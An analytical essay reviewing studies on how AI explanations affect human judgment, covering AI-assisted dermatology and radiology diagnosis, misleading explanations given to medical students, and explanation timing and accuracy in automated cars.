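Xu, Hu and colleagues quote that sentence in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). It comes from an explanation of a harmless mole that their AI had mistaken for melanoma. They suggest that written reasons persuade people in two ways. A sentence is easier to follow than a heatmap or a set of similar photographs, and this ease makes the answer feel right. Naming a feature also directs attention to it, so someone who has just read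 "irregular border" may see a slightly ragged edge as irregular. The study measured how much the explanations persuaded people but did not test these two mechanisms separately.

The explanations in the study gave readers little chance of noticing a mistake. After a network made the diagnosis, the researchers sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and asked which visible features supported the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the network's calculation, so it could identify what had determined the diagnosis only by coincidence. It also wrote reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. It rarely invented features and more often cited warning signs that were only partly present, so a reader who checked for false statements would have found few.

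*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers another account of why explanations persuade people, based on argument rather than an experiment. A system's stated reasons resemble a person thinking a problem through, which makes the system look capable of judgment. People then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. If this is right, the same text should sway a lay person more than a specialist.

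### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They first learned the standard warning signs and practised on two examples. Each person then judged 12 photographs, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

Each person saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others added a heatmap, three similar photographs or a written explanation. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, from before to after they saw the AI's answer.

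| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every display raised overall accuracy, and the average rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where people improved by 11 points. They were already good at spotting melanomas, and the AI made no measurable difference there.

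Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, which suggests that people followed the AI more without becoming better at judging it. Compared with the simplest display, the extra gain of 4.8 points (P = 0.18) and the extra loss of 6.5 points (P = 0.11) are not statistically significant separately. Together, they widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which is significant (P = 0.03). It is therefore fairly certain that written explanations made people follow the AI more, but much less certain by how much.

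The quality of the explanation did little to protect people from wrong answers. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 9 points more from poor text than from poorly matched photographs, and about 11 points more than from poor heatmaps. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article on the study, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague reason fits many moles, so people can't easily see when it doesn't fit the one they are judging.

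Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate at the start (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). They conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But they classed anyone who misjudged both of the cases the AI got wrong as deferential, and someone who is bad at judging moles could do that while ignoring the AI.

### When a written explanation is worth adding

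A designer can use these figures to estimate how accurate an AI must be before a written explanation does more good than harm. Let $p$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, and let $w$ say how many times worse it is to lose a correct answer than it is good to gain one. Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, the explanation pays if

$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,w\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{6.5\,w}{4.8+6.5\,w}$$

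If gains and losses count equally, the AI must be right in more than 57.5% of cases for the explanation to do more good than harm. If a loss counts five times as much as a gain, the threshold is 87.1%, above the 83.3% in the study. At 83.3%, the explanation does more good than harm only if a loss counts less than about 3.7 times as much as a gain.

The same calculation shows when it is worth giving people the AI's answer at all.

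| Comparison | AI accuracy needed, losses count equally | AI accuracy needed, losses count five times |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, compared with no AI | 62.9% | 89.5% |
| Written explanation, compared with no AI | 61.2% | 88.7% |
| Written explanation, compared with diagnosis only | 57.5% | 87.1% |

If losses counted five times as much, the people in this study would have done best with no AI. That weight may be reasonable when someone dismisses a melanoma and delays treatment, but not when someone sees a doctor about a harmless mole. The published losses combine both mistakes, so a designer would need to measure each one separately before choosing a weight.

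These thresholds are rough, because the 4.8 and 6.5 points are uncertain and people may not follow a better or worse AI to the same extent. GPT-4V is also an old model, and the researchers told it which diagnosis to defend, so its explanations may be more or less persuasive than a current model's.

### Whether the physicians had anything to lose

In a harder task set by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The AI they used was right in about 79% of cases. The main results cover four diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time.

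All four displays improved first-diagnosis accuracy, by 25.8 points with the AI's diagnosis and confidence alone, by 21 to 22 points with a heatmap or similar photographs, and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe's article reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true on average, but the 8.1-point gap between showing no explanation and showing a written one is not statistically significant. The preprint gives the P value for this gap as 0.268 in one place and 0.205 in another.

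Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. The scoring also misses some deference, because a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scored zero both times. The mole task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a correct one and lost a point. To measure deference, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

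The physicians may also have been reluctant to follow any advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, far less often than the AI's. Their accuracy was about 60% when all three of their entries were counted, so they often listed the correct diagnosis second or third. Such caution limits the harm from wrong advice, but it also means that physicians benefit less when the AI is right.

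A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task better supports the idea that expertise helps. The students relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the share who were deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Experience probably has a protective effect, but it is poorly measured because that share still depends on the flawed definition of deference.

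Written explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This helps physicians decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

### Clinicians who started at 73%

An earlier experiment tested clinicians who were more accurate without AI. US regulators had recommended explanations partly so that clinicians could catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations helped clinicians do this. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the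 patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased towards a shortcut. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
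| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped slightly or not at all. Yet the heatmaps showed clear signs of bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

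Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the picture and what it is meant to communicate. A developer who saw highlighted bones would suspect a shortcut, but a clinician may not know that the highlighting can reveal one. The 11-point loss also suggests that the small losses in the dermatology study reflect the task more than how physicians in general respond to explanations.

### Steering medical students to a wrong answer

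In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 received no explanations, another received correct ones from an AI, and a third received plausible but misleading ones, which often started from true premises.

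According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with either kind. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The misleading explanations strongly steered students toward specific wrong answers. Among students who saw them, 70% of errors were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. The promoted wrong option's share of all answers rose from about 20% to 64%.

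Correct explanations changed only 2% of answers, which is puzzling given how many students the misleading ones swayed. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. The students also scored about what they would have by guessing, if the questions had the usual five options, and the article first appeared in an unedited version that may contain errors. The trial is only weak evidence that correct explanations are useless, though it is good evidence that a plausible wrong explanation can sway a beginner.

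### Answering before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Someone who has already decided that a mole is harmless can test the AI's reasons against that judgment instead of basing a first opinion on them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article on their study, states that the order of these steps mattered almost as much as who was judging.

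The data give much weaker support for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer first and showed others the advice from the start. Final accuracy differed by only 0.5 points among lay people, and the 2-point difference among physicians was not significant. When people saw the advice first, the share who were deferential was about 8 points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians given written explanations. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The comparison of final accuracy is also uneven, because people who saw the advice first gave their final answers with it hidden.

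The mole results give a stronger reason for doubt. Only people who answered first gave an unaided answer from which to measure a change, so the 21.1-point loss with written explanations must come from them, and many gave up a correct answer despite having already committed to it.

An AI can still make people more certain when they commit to an answer before seeing its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. Some of that increase may come from looking at the mammograms twice, which can't be ruled out because no group did a second reading without AI.

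Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's adds more time to some tasks than to others. A first guess about a mole takes seconds, but in Kraft and colleagues' sleep study this order roughly doubled the working time, and most scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. A hospital might still collect first answers for a few weeks to measure how often staff abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer.

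### Prompts that force reflection

A system can also interrupt users before it accepts their decision, for example by asking how likely the AI is to be right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a test of this idea with physicians who read a patient's history and an AI's list of possible diagnoses. One group also completed a step meant to match their trust to the AI's accuracy. That group was no more accurate than the other and overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

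The researchers suggest that the step failed partly because the physicians were not warned that they trusted the AI too much. They contrast this trial with an earlier drone simulator experiment, where the system warned people who stayed too confident as the AI got worse. Asking for an opinion about the AI gives a physician no new information about the patient. A prompt such as "Which feature of this mole does not fit melanoma?" would at least make the user look at the image again, though this trial cannot show whether it would work better.

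If a prompt took 20 seconds and a nurse received 30 alerts in a shift, the prompts would take up ten minutes, and the nurse might soon lose patience and type anything to dismiss them. Interrupting only people who are about to replace their own answer with the AI's would take less time and patience.

Xu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a stricter version in which the system requests a second human opinion when the AI's advice substantially changes the user's first assessment. If clinicians changed their answers as often as the trainee radiologists did, about one reading in ten would need a second opinion. The rule would catch some cases in which the AI's advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct answer, but none in which it reinforces a wrong one.

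### Showing uncertainty and warning of errors

A confidence figure takes almost no time to read, but it did not protect the lay people in the dermatology study. Those with the simplest display saw the AI's confidence and still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the confidence was lower in those cases. If it was not, people could not have used it to spot the AI's errors.

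Designers can also tell users how often the AI fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians and looked for a made-up disease in images of tissue with dark and light cells. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no information. They conclude that warning people of errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The task was artificial, and real clinicians have more knowledge, but the warning is easy to try.

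Users cannot tell from a general error rate which answers are wrong. If the rate makes them equally sceptical of every answer, they will also reject more correct advice. That could still be worthwhile for the mole task, where losses from wrong advice may count for more than gains. Xu would also like health software to warn users plainly when they should not rely heavily on an answer, which requires a system that can detect its own weak answers.

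### Showing evidence against the answer

In the dermatology study, the software showed only similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction, so a person whose harmless mole the AI had called melanoma saw three melanomas. Xu and colleagues suggest showing conflicting features to clinicians who disagree with the AI. A simple version for lay people would show the most similar melanomas beside the most similar harmless moles. Users would have more to compare, and they might start to doubt correct answers. Adding options is not enough by itself, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

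Adding a second kind of explanation may also expose a mistake. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations alone caused significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful display. A heatmap that highlights an odd part of the X-ray might give readers a reason to doubt a fluent written explanation.

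When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations that radiologists had rated as containing a lot of correct information misled the participants, while those with low ratings helped them notice the error. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led people to agree. A developer who improves the explanations without improving the diagnoses could therefore make wrong answers harder to catch.

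Heatmaps may also help users doubt an AI's wrong predictions about genetic syndromes that affect the face. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, wrong predictions lowered users' confidence by 0.154 with heatmaps and by 0.056 without them. The margins of error were large, and lower confidence helps only if the user then orders a test or changes the diagnosis.

### Training people to question the reasons

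Teng and colleagues want medical schools to teach students to appraise AI output critically. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students early in their training could not reliably tell whether the AI was helping or harming them. Hayden and colleagues propose courses on AI's limitations, practice cases with AI and teacher-led discussions, but did not test this programme.

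Short lessons are unlikely to be enough. The lay people in the dermatology study had learned the warning signs of melanoma and read instructions about the AI and its explanations only minutes before it misled them. The commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* cites work by Xin and colleagues that links more engagement with AI to greater knowledge of AI, and that knowledge to better critical thinking. But this may be because people who already think critically use these tools more.

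Practice cases should include wrong AI answers with convincing explanations, and students should find out afterwards which ones fooled them. This training takes teaching time and cannot reach most people who consult an app about a mole.

### Leaving the reasons out

Lack and colleagues would discourage systems from giving users any reasons for their outputs. For lay people judging moles, this would leave most of the harm from wrong diagnoses in place. When the AI was wrong, people lost 21.1 points with a written explanation, and they would still have lost 14.6 with the diagnosis alone. Without the explanation, they would also have scored 4.8 points lower when the AI was right.

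An app for the public could leave out the diagnosis too. Xu suggests that it should help people prepare for a doctor's visit by gathering what they have noticed and learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. Some users would dislike an app that doesn't answer their question and might turn to a chatbot that does. A developer could test the idea by comparing how many people with a suspicious mole make an appointment after using a version that gives a diagnosis and how many do after using one that doesn't.

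## Explaining a car's behaviour to passengers and drivers

A person in a car can check many of its explanations by looking out of the window, whereas someone using an app to assess a mole often can't tell when the app's reason is wrong. What makes an explanation good depends on the person's role in the car. A driver who may have to take over needs to know in time what the car cannot handle, while a passenger in a driverless car can do little beyond asking questions or stopping the ride.

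An explanation works for drivers if they take over when necessary, drive well afterwards and otherwise leave the car in control. Researchers can measure this through reaction times, steering, collisions and unnecessary takeovers. They can also measure whether passengers understand what happened, feel less safe in a car that is less safe, and stop the ride when they should. A high trust rating does not establish any of these outcomes, but most experiments on in-car explanations ask people to rate their trust, comfort or understanding, usually in a simulator or after a video.

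### Giving a driver time to take over

To take over from the car, a driver who has been reading has to look up, work out what is happening and return to the controls. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted after 3.0. In another study it cites, drivers who had 5 seconds reacted faster than drivers who had 7, but took over less well. Another found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control.

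For their own experiment, Wiehr and colleagues put 23 people aged 21 to 29 in a simulator, where they played a puzzle game while the car drove itself towards a construction zone. Each time there was a hazard, such as a reckless driver or a truck with a loose load. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep told them to take over. Everyone tried four versions:

1. the beep alone
2. a general spoken warning 15 seconds before the beep
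3. a spoken reason straight after the beep
4. the warning and the reason 15 seconds before the beep

The drivers preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone. One explanation described a car that kept changing lanes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and ended with the instruction to take over. In English it is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, so playing it after the beep would use up nearly all the time the driver has. A full explanation is therefore practical only when the car can predict the problem about half a minute ahead, as it might with roadworks on its map. A sudden hazard leaves time for a few words at most.

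Drivers don't always prefer the explanations that make them safest. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simulated driving study by Koo and colleagues, people drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) uses the same study to warn that explanations can overload drivers and distract them. It recommends alerting drivers when the automation makes a decision, when conditions change substantially, when a sensor fails and when they must take over.

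Wiehr and colleagues cite a study of takeovers in which early spoken and visual explanations of the right manoeuvre made drivers respond faster and left them more time before they would have hit an obstacle. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, cite another in which showing how uncertain the car was, on a display at the edge of drivers' vision, reduced their workload and improved their takeovers. These outcomes are better measures than trust, but none of these studies shows that explanations prevent crashes on real roads.

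### The theories drivers build for themselves

Drivers who get no explanation for what their car does come up with their own, like the clinicians who misunderstood the sepsis alert. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who had owned partly automated cars for at least six months, 12 of them Teslas. One thought the system became overwhelmed in cities because it sensed too many moving things. Another believed it stopped working on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little to sense. A third concluded that his car would avoid only objects that looked like traffic cones.

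Sudden braking for no visible reason was the hardest behaviour to explain. One driver, whose car braked at 75 miles per hour with traffic behind, suspected the shadows of overpasses. Shadows also appear in complaints to NHTSA. Another driver wondered whether the camera had mistaken something on the road for a hole, but admitted having no real idea.

These theories affect when people use the system. One driver kept it off near crowded boardwalks, and another distrusted it in snow because sudden braking could make the car skid. Their caution is sensible even if they are wrong about the cause, because drivers can learn from experience where a system fails without learning why. A wrong theory becomes dangerous when someone applies it to a new situation. A driver who blames shadows may relax on a cloudy day, when the car could still brake for an overhead sign. A short message after the car brakes,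 such as "Braked for a stopped vehicle", would at least show the driver what the software had detected, even if no vehicle was there.

Control also returned to drivers unexpectedly. One driver complained that the car "dumps me out of autopilot" whenever things became slightly confusing. Another described rural bends where the system switched off because it could not see around the corner. Some drivers took control by accident when they touched the brake or gripped the wheel too hard. However, one interviewee had always found the reason for a handover obvious.

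Drivers had almost no way to check their theories. Only one described using a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and he never learned what they did with it. Only one could obtain her car's logs, a right she had under California's privacy law. The interviews cannot show how common such theories are or whether they lead to crashes. Perry and Ammari recruited drivers partly through social media and at charging stations, so these drivers may be unusually interested in the technology.

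### What the car is doing, or why

Passengers don't have to take over the driving, and they may not always need to know why the car acts as it does. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations on mixed-reality displays in real cars on the road. Some displays showed what the car had detected, some showed what its software was focusing on, and some showed both. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and their own awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reason for the car's behaviour.

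Passengers can also check such a display against the view outside. If it shows a cyclist they can see, they know that the car has detected the cyclist, but not whether the car will leave enough room. Kaufman and colleagues note that Waymo and Tesla cars already have displays that communicate with the people inside, but the experiments described here tested researchers' own designs.

When people do want a reason for a car's behaviour, they like to be told its purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic, seen from above. They described what a blue car did and explained it in three ways: by the purpose of its actions, by what had influenced it, and by what change in the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986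 of the explanations.

People rated explanations higher the more they seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, and this feature predicted ratings better than any other the researchers measured. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped at a crossing. An explanation about obeying the law and protecting the pedestrians averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. People who wrote about a "self-driving car" referred to purposes as much as people who wrote about a "car".

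The type of explanation mattered less than these examples suggest. Explanations by purpose and by influence scored only slightly higher than counterfactual ones, and 73% of all the explanations mixed at least two approaches. Counterfactuals may also have advantages that this experiment did not measure. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict what simpler systems would do, such as one that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive.

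The quality score combined ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was, so it measured plausibility, not faithfulness. A designer can use the wording people prefer, but has to test separately whether it describes the car's behaviour accurately.

A message can also reassure people without explaining much. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Le and colleagues analysed responses from 270 people who watched simulated driving with no explanation, a rational one or an emotional one. Compared with no explanation, the rational style raised trust by 0.16 points and lowered perceived risk by 0.25, while the emotional style raised trust by 0.27 and lowered perceived risk by 0.34. The changes are small, and they show that trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success, since an emotional message raised it at least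 as much as a rational one.

### Before or after the manoeuvre

People tend to prefer an explanation before the car acts. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), 32 people rode in a simulated Level 4 car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. In a fourth version, they heard the explanation first and could then approve or reject the action. Explaining beforehand was associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

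The events included route changes because of construction or a hazard ahead, which a car can announce in advance. When a car makes an emergency stop for a child who has just run into the road, it can only give a message during or just after the braking, or give none.

### Speaking at every event, or only at some

Passengers often have other things to do than listen to a car explain everything it does. Kim and colleagues found that the estimated risk of the traffic situation could be used to decide when to show an explanation, particularly for passengers who felt overwhelmed by information. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two versions of a spoken assistant in a study of 41 people aged 19 to 30, who sat as passengers in a virtual-reality car. One version spoke immediately at all six events in the ride. For the selective version, the researchers had decided for each event whether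 the assistant would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or stay silent.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with the version that always spoke first and the selective one second.

| Event | Passenger was | Selective version | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
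| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Using a phone on and off | Spoke at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Using a phone on and off | Waited | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

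Delaying messages worked best. Passengers found the delayed messages more appropriate and less interrupting, with no measurable loss of usefulness. Withholding messages also reduced interruption but made them less useful, partly because passengers can't use information they never receive. Average trust was practically the same in both versions, at 4.95 and 4.96.

Passengers rated the message about the emergency vehicle 0.56 points more interrupting in the selective version, even though the message and its timing were identical in both versions. Perhaps a voice stands out more in a quiet car. Interruption ratings for the other events differed by at least 1.4 points, so those differences are unlikely to be a side effect of this kind.

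Some passengers worried when the car stayed silent, even about an event they could see. They had wanted the message about the pedestrian to confirm that the car had noticed. People who trusted automated cars more before the experiment rated the selective version more favourably, with a correlation of 0.79 between prior trust and rated appropriateness. Those who trusted the cars less seemed to want more confirmation.

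A screen could provide that confirmation without interrupting anyone, for example by outlining the pedestrian with no spoken message. This would fit Kim and colleagues' results, though neither study tested the combination. Someone looking at a phone would miss the screen, so urgent messages still need sound. Kaufman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both presented speech and text together, so comparing voice with screen needs a separate experiment.

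### How specific to be

Passengers can notice that a car has mistaken a bus for a van if its explanation is "van ahead", but not if it is "vehicle ahead". Omeiza and colleagues (journal version 2025) took 39 people on three virtual-reality drives of about four minutes each. The car always drove correctly, but its explanations differed. On one drive they were vague, using "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for any traffic light. On the other two they were specific, but the researchers added errors to one of 22 explanations on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other.

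| Average response | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times they pressed a button because they felt unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

According to the study's summary, people felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones when the car made few errors, but the difference was only 0.04 points and not statistically significant. Being specific made little difference by itself. Frequent visible errors made people feel more anxious and less safe than a single error did.

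Vague messages keep passengers calm however often the software is wrong, which makes them tempting for a company. That calm was justified in this experiment, because the researchers made sure the errors did not affect the driving. On a real road, software that mislabels half of what it mentions would be alarming. One reasonable compromise is to be specific only about details that affect the manoeuvre. For example, the messages could say whether the light is red or green, but not whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a bus, which seldom matters to a passenger. The company should still record the errors that vague messages hide, so that its engineers can see them.

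Vague wording also leaves out details that can help. *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports from two large online studies that specific explanations of the risk and the car's plan can reduce discomfort and improve understanding.

### Letting passengers ask

Passengers could instead ask for the details they want. In Molaei and colleagues' first study, 17 people questioned a supposedly driverless car, and they asked about much more than the reason for its last manoeuvre. About 24% of their questions, such as whether anyone was hurt, were attempts to repair trust after something had gone wrong. Another 23% were about what the car can do and how it works. In 18.5% of the questions, people tested a guess about the car's behaviour, and in another 18.5% they disputed its decisions. The remaining 15.5% were about its status and surroundings, such as the speed limit.

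In a second study, 83 people, divided into four groups, watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes and took a quiz about each. The median quiz scores show that asking questions was not enough.

| What people received after each video | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7 |
| Answers to their questions | 58.3 |
| A written explanation | 65.1 |
| A written explanation and answers to their questions | 65.1 |

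People who could only ask questions did no better, within the margin of error, than people who received nothing. Only 42% of their questions were about events in the video, so they often missed what the quiz covered. The written explanation gave people this information without requiring them to think of the right question. It also had an advantage because it drew on the same expert notes as the quiz.

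The answers came from GPT-3, a language model that is now very old. It had the notes on each video and answered questions about the event correctly 95% of the time. It answered other questions, such as how automated cars work, correctly 61% of the time in the group that could only ask questions and 48% of the time in the group that also had the written explanation. A current model would probably know more about automated cars in general, but it would still need the car's records to explain a particular manoeuvre.

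The videos came from a study of ordinary human drivers, and the researchers rewrote the experts' notes as if the car were speaking. The experiment therefore shows that text helps people understand an event, but it didn't test whether text helps them understand a driving model. It supports giving robotaxi passengers a short account after a serious incident and letting them ask for more.

### Wrong explanations, identical driving

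Kaufman and colleagues tested directly how passengers react to wrong explanations. Online, 232 people with an average age of 23.6 watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, such as one in which the car braked for a pedestrian. Each person saw nine scenes, three times each. The driving was identical every time, and only the explanation changed:

- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"
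- wrong reason: the car brakes for a cyclist, although the road user is a pedestrian
- wrong action and reason: the car is merging right because of a cyclist, although it is braking for a pedestrian

The explanations were shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud. The researchers later removed three of the 27 scenes because the driving in them was not perfect. The first three rows below show averages on a scale from 0 to 10.

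| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People were less satisfied with a wrong explanation, and they also lost confidence in the driving, even though it had not changed. A wrong reason alone caused nearly two thirds of the total fall in confidence. The experiment can't show the effect of a wrong description of the action by itself, because every wrong description came with a wrong reason.

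The researchers then compared wrong descriptions that would have meant an accident, if the car had really done what they described, with those that would have been harmless. Satisfaction was 0.46 points lower for the accident descriptions, and confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but this could be due to chance (P = 0.07), and there was no significant effect on whether people would rely on the car. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that so few people were still willing to rely on it that the number could not fall much further.

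Greater danger in the real situation had a separate effect, making people less comfortable and less willing to rely on the car. They were more willing to rely on it when the scene was harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted they could do better.

Participants watched the same scene three times, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a single ride. Because every video had an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. After 27 videos, many with errors, participants' general trust in automated cars had not measurably changed, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

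### A mistake or sound caution?

It may have been reasonable for people to lose confidence in the car when its commentary was bad, even though it drove well. They were judging its ability from 27 clips of up to 30 seconds each, which is at most 13.5 minutes of driving, with every scene repeated. Serious faults in an automated car are rare, so a few minutes of good driving are weak evidence of how it will handle the next hazard.

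Whether a wrong explanation should count against the driving depends on where it comes from. Let $F$ mean that the car has a fault that could affect its driving, and $E$ that the passenger hears a wrong explanation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(\text{not }F\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid \text{not }F)}$$

Suppose a passenger initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the car is faulty. If a faulty car is ten times as likely as a sound one to make a particular error, seeing that error should raise the passenger's estimate to about 9%. If both are equally likely to make it, the estimate should stay at 1%.

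The first case is realistic when the explanation and the driving depend on the same perception software. If a passenger in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe had heard its changing labels for the woman with the bicycle, they would have been right to worry. The second case is closer to a car whose explanations come from a language model loosely connected to the driving software, and driving models sometimes generate wrong reasons for safe paths. Even then, a mismatch between the explanation and the car's movement can be a warning, as it was in Yu and colleagues' sample.

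Kaufman and colleagues' participants did not know how the explanations were produced, so it was reasonable for them to lose some confidence. There is no way to tell whether a drop of 1.5 or 2.3 points was the right size, because the imaginary car had no known fault rate. Their stronger reaction to dangerous errors is also defensible, because someone who hears that the car is turning into oncoming traffic may reasonably fear that the software treated that as an option, which would be a more serious fault than one that led to a wrong turn.

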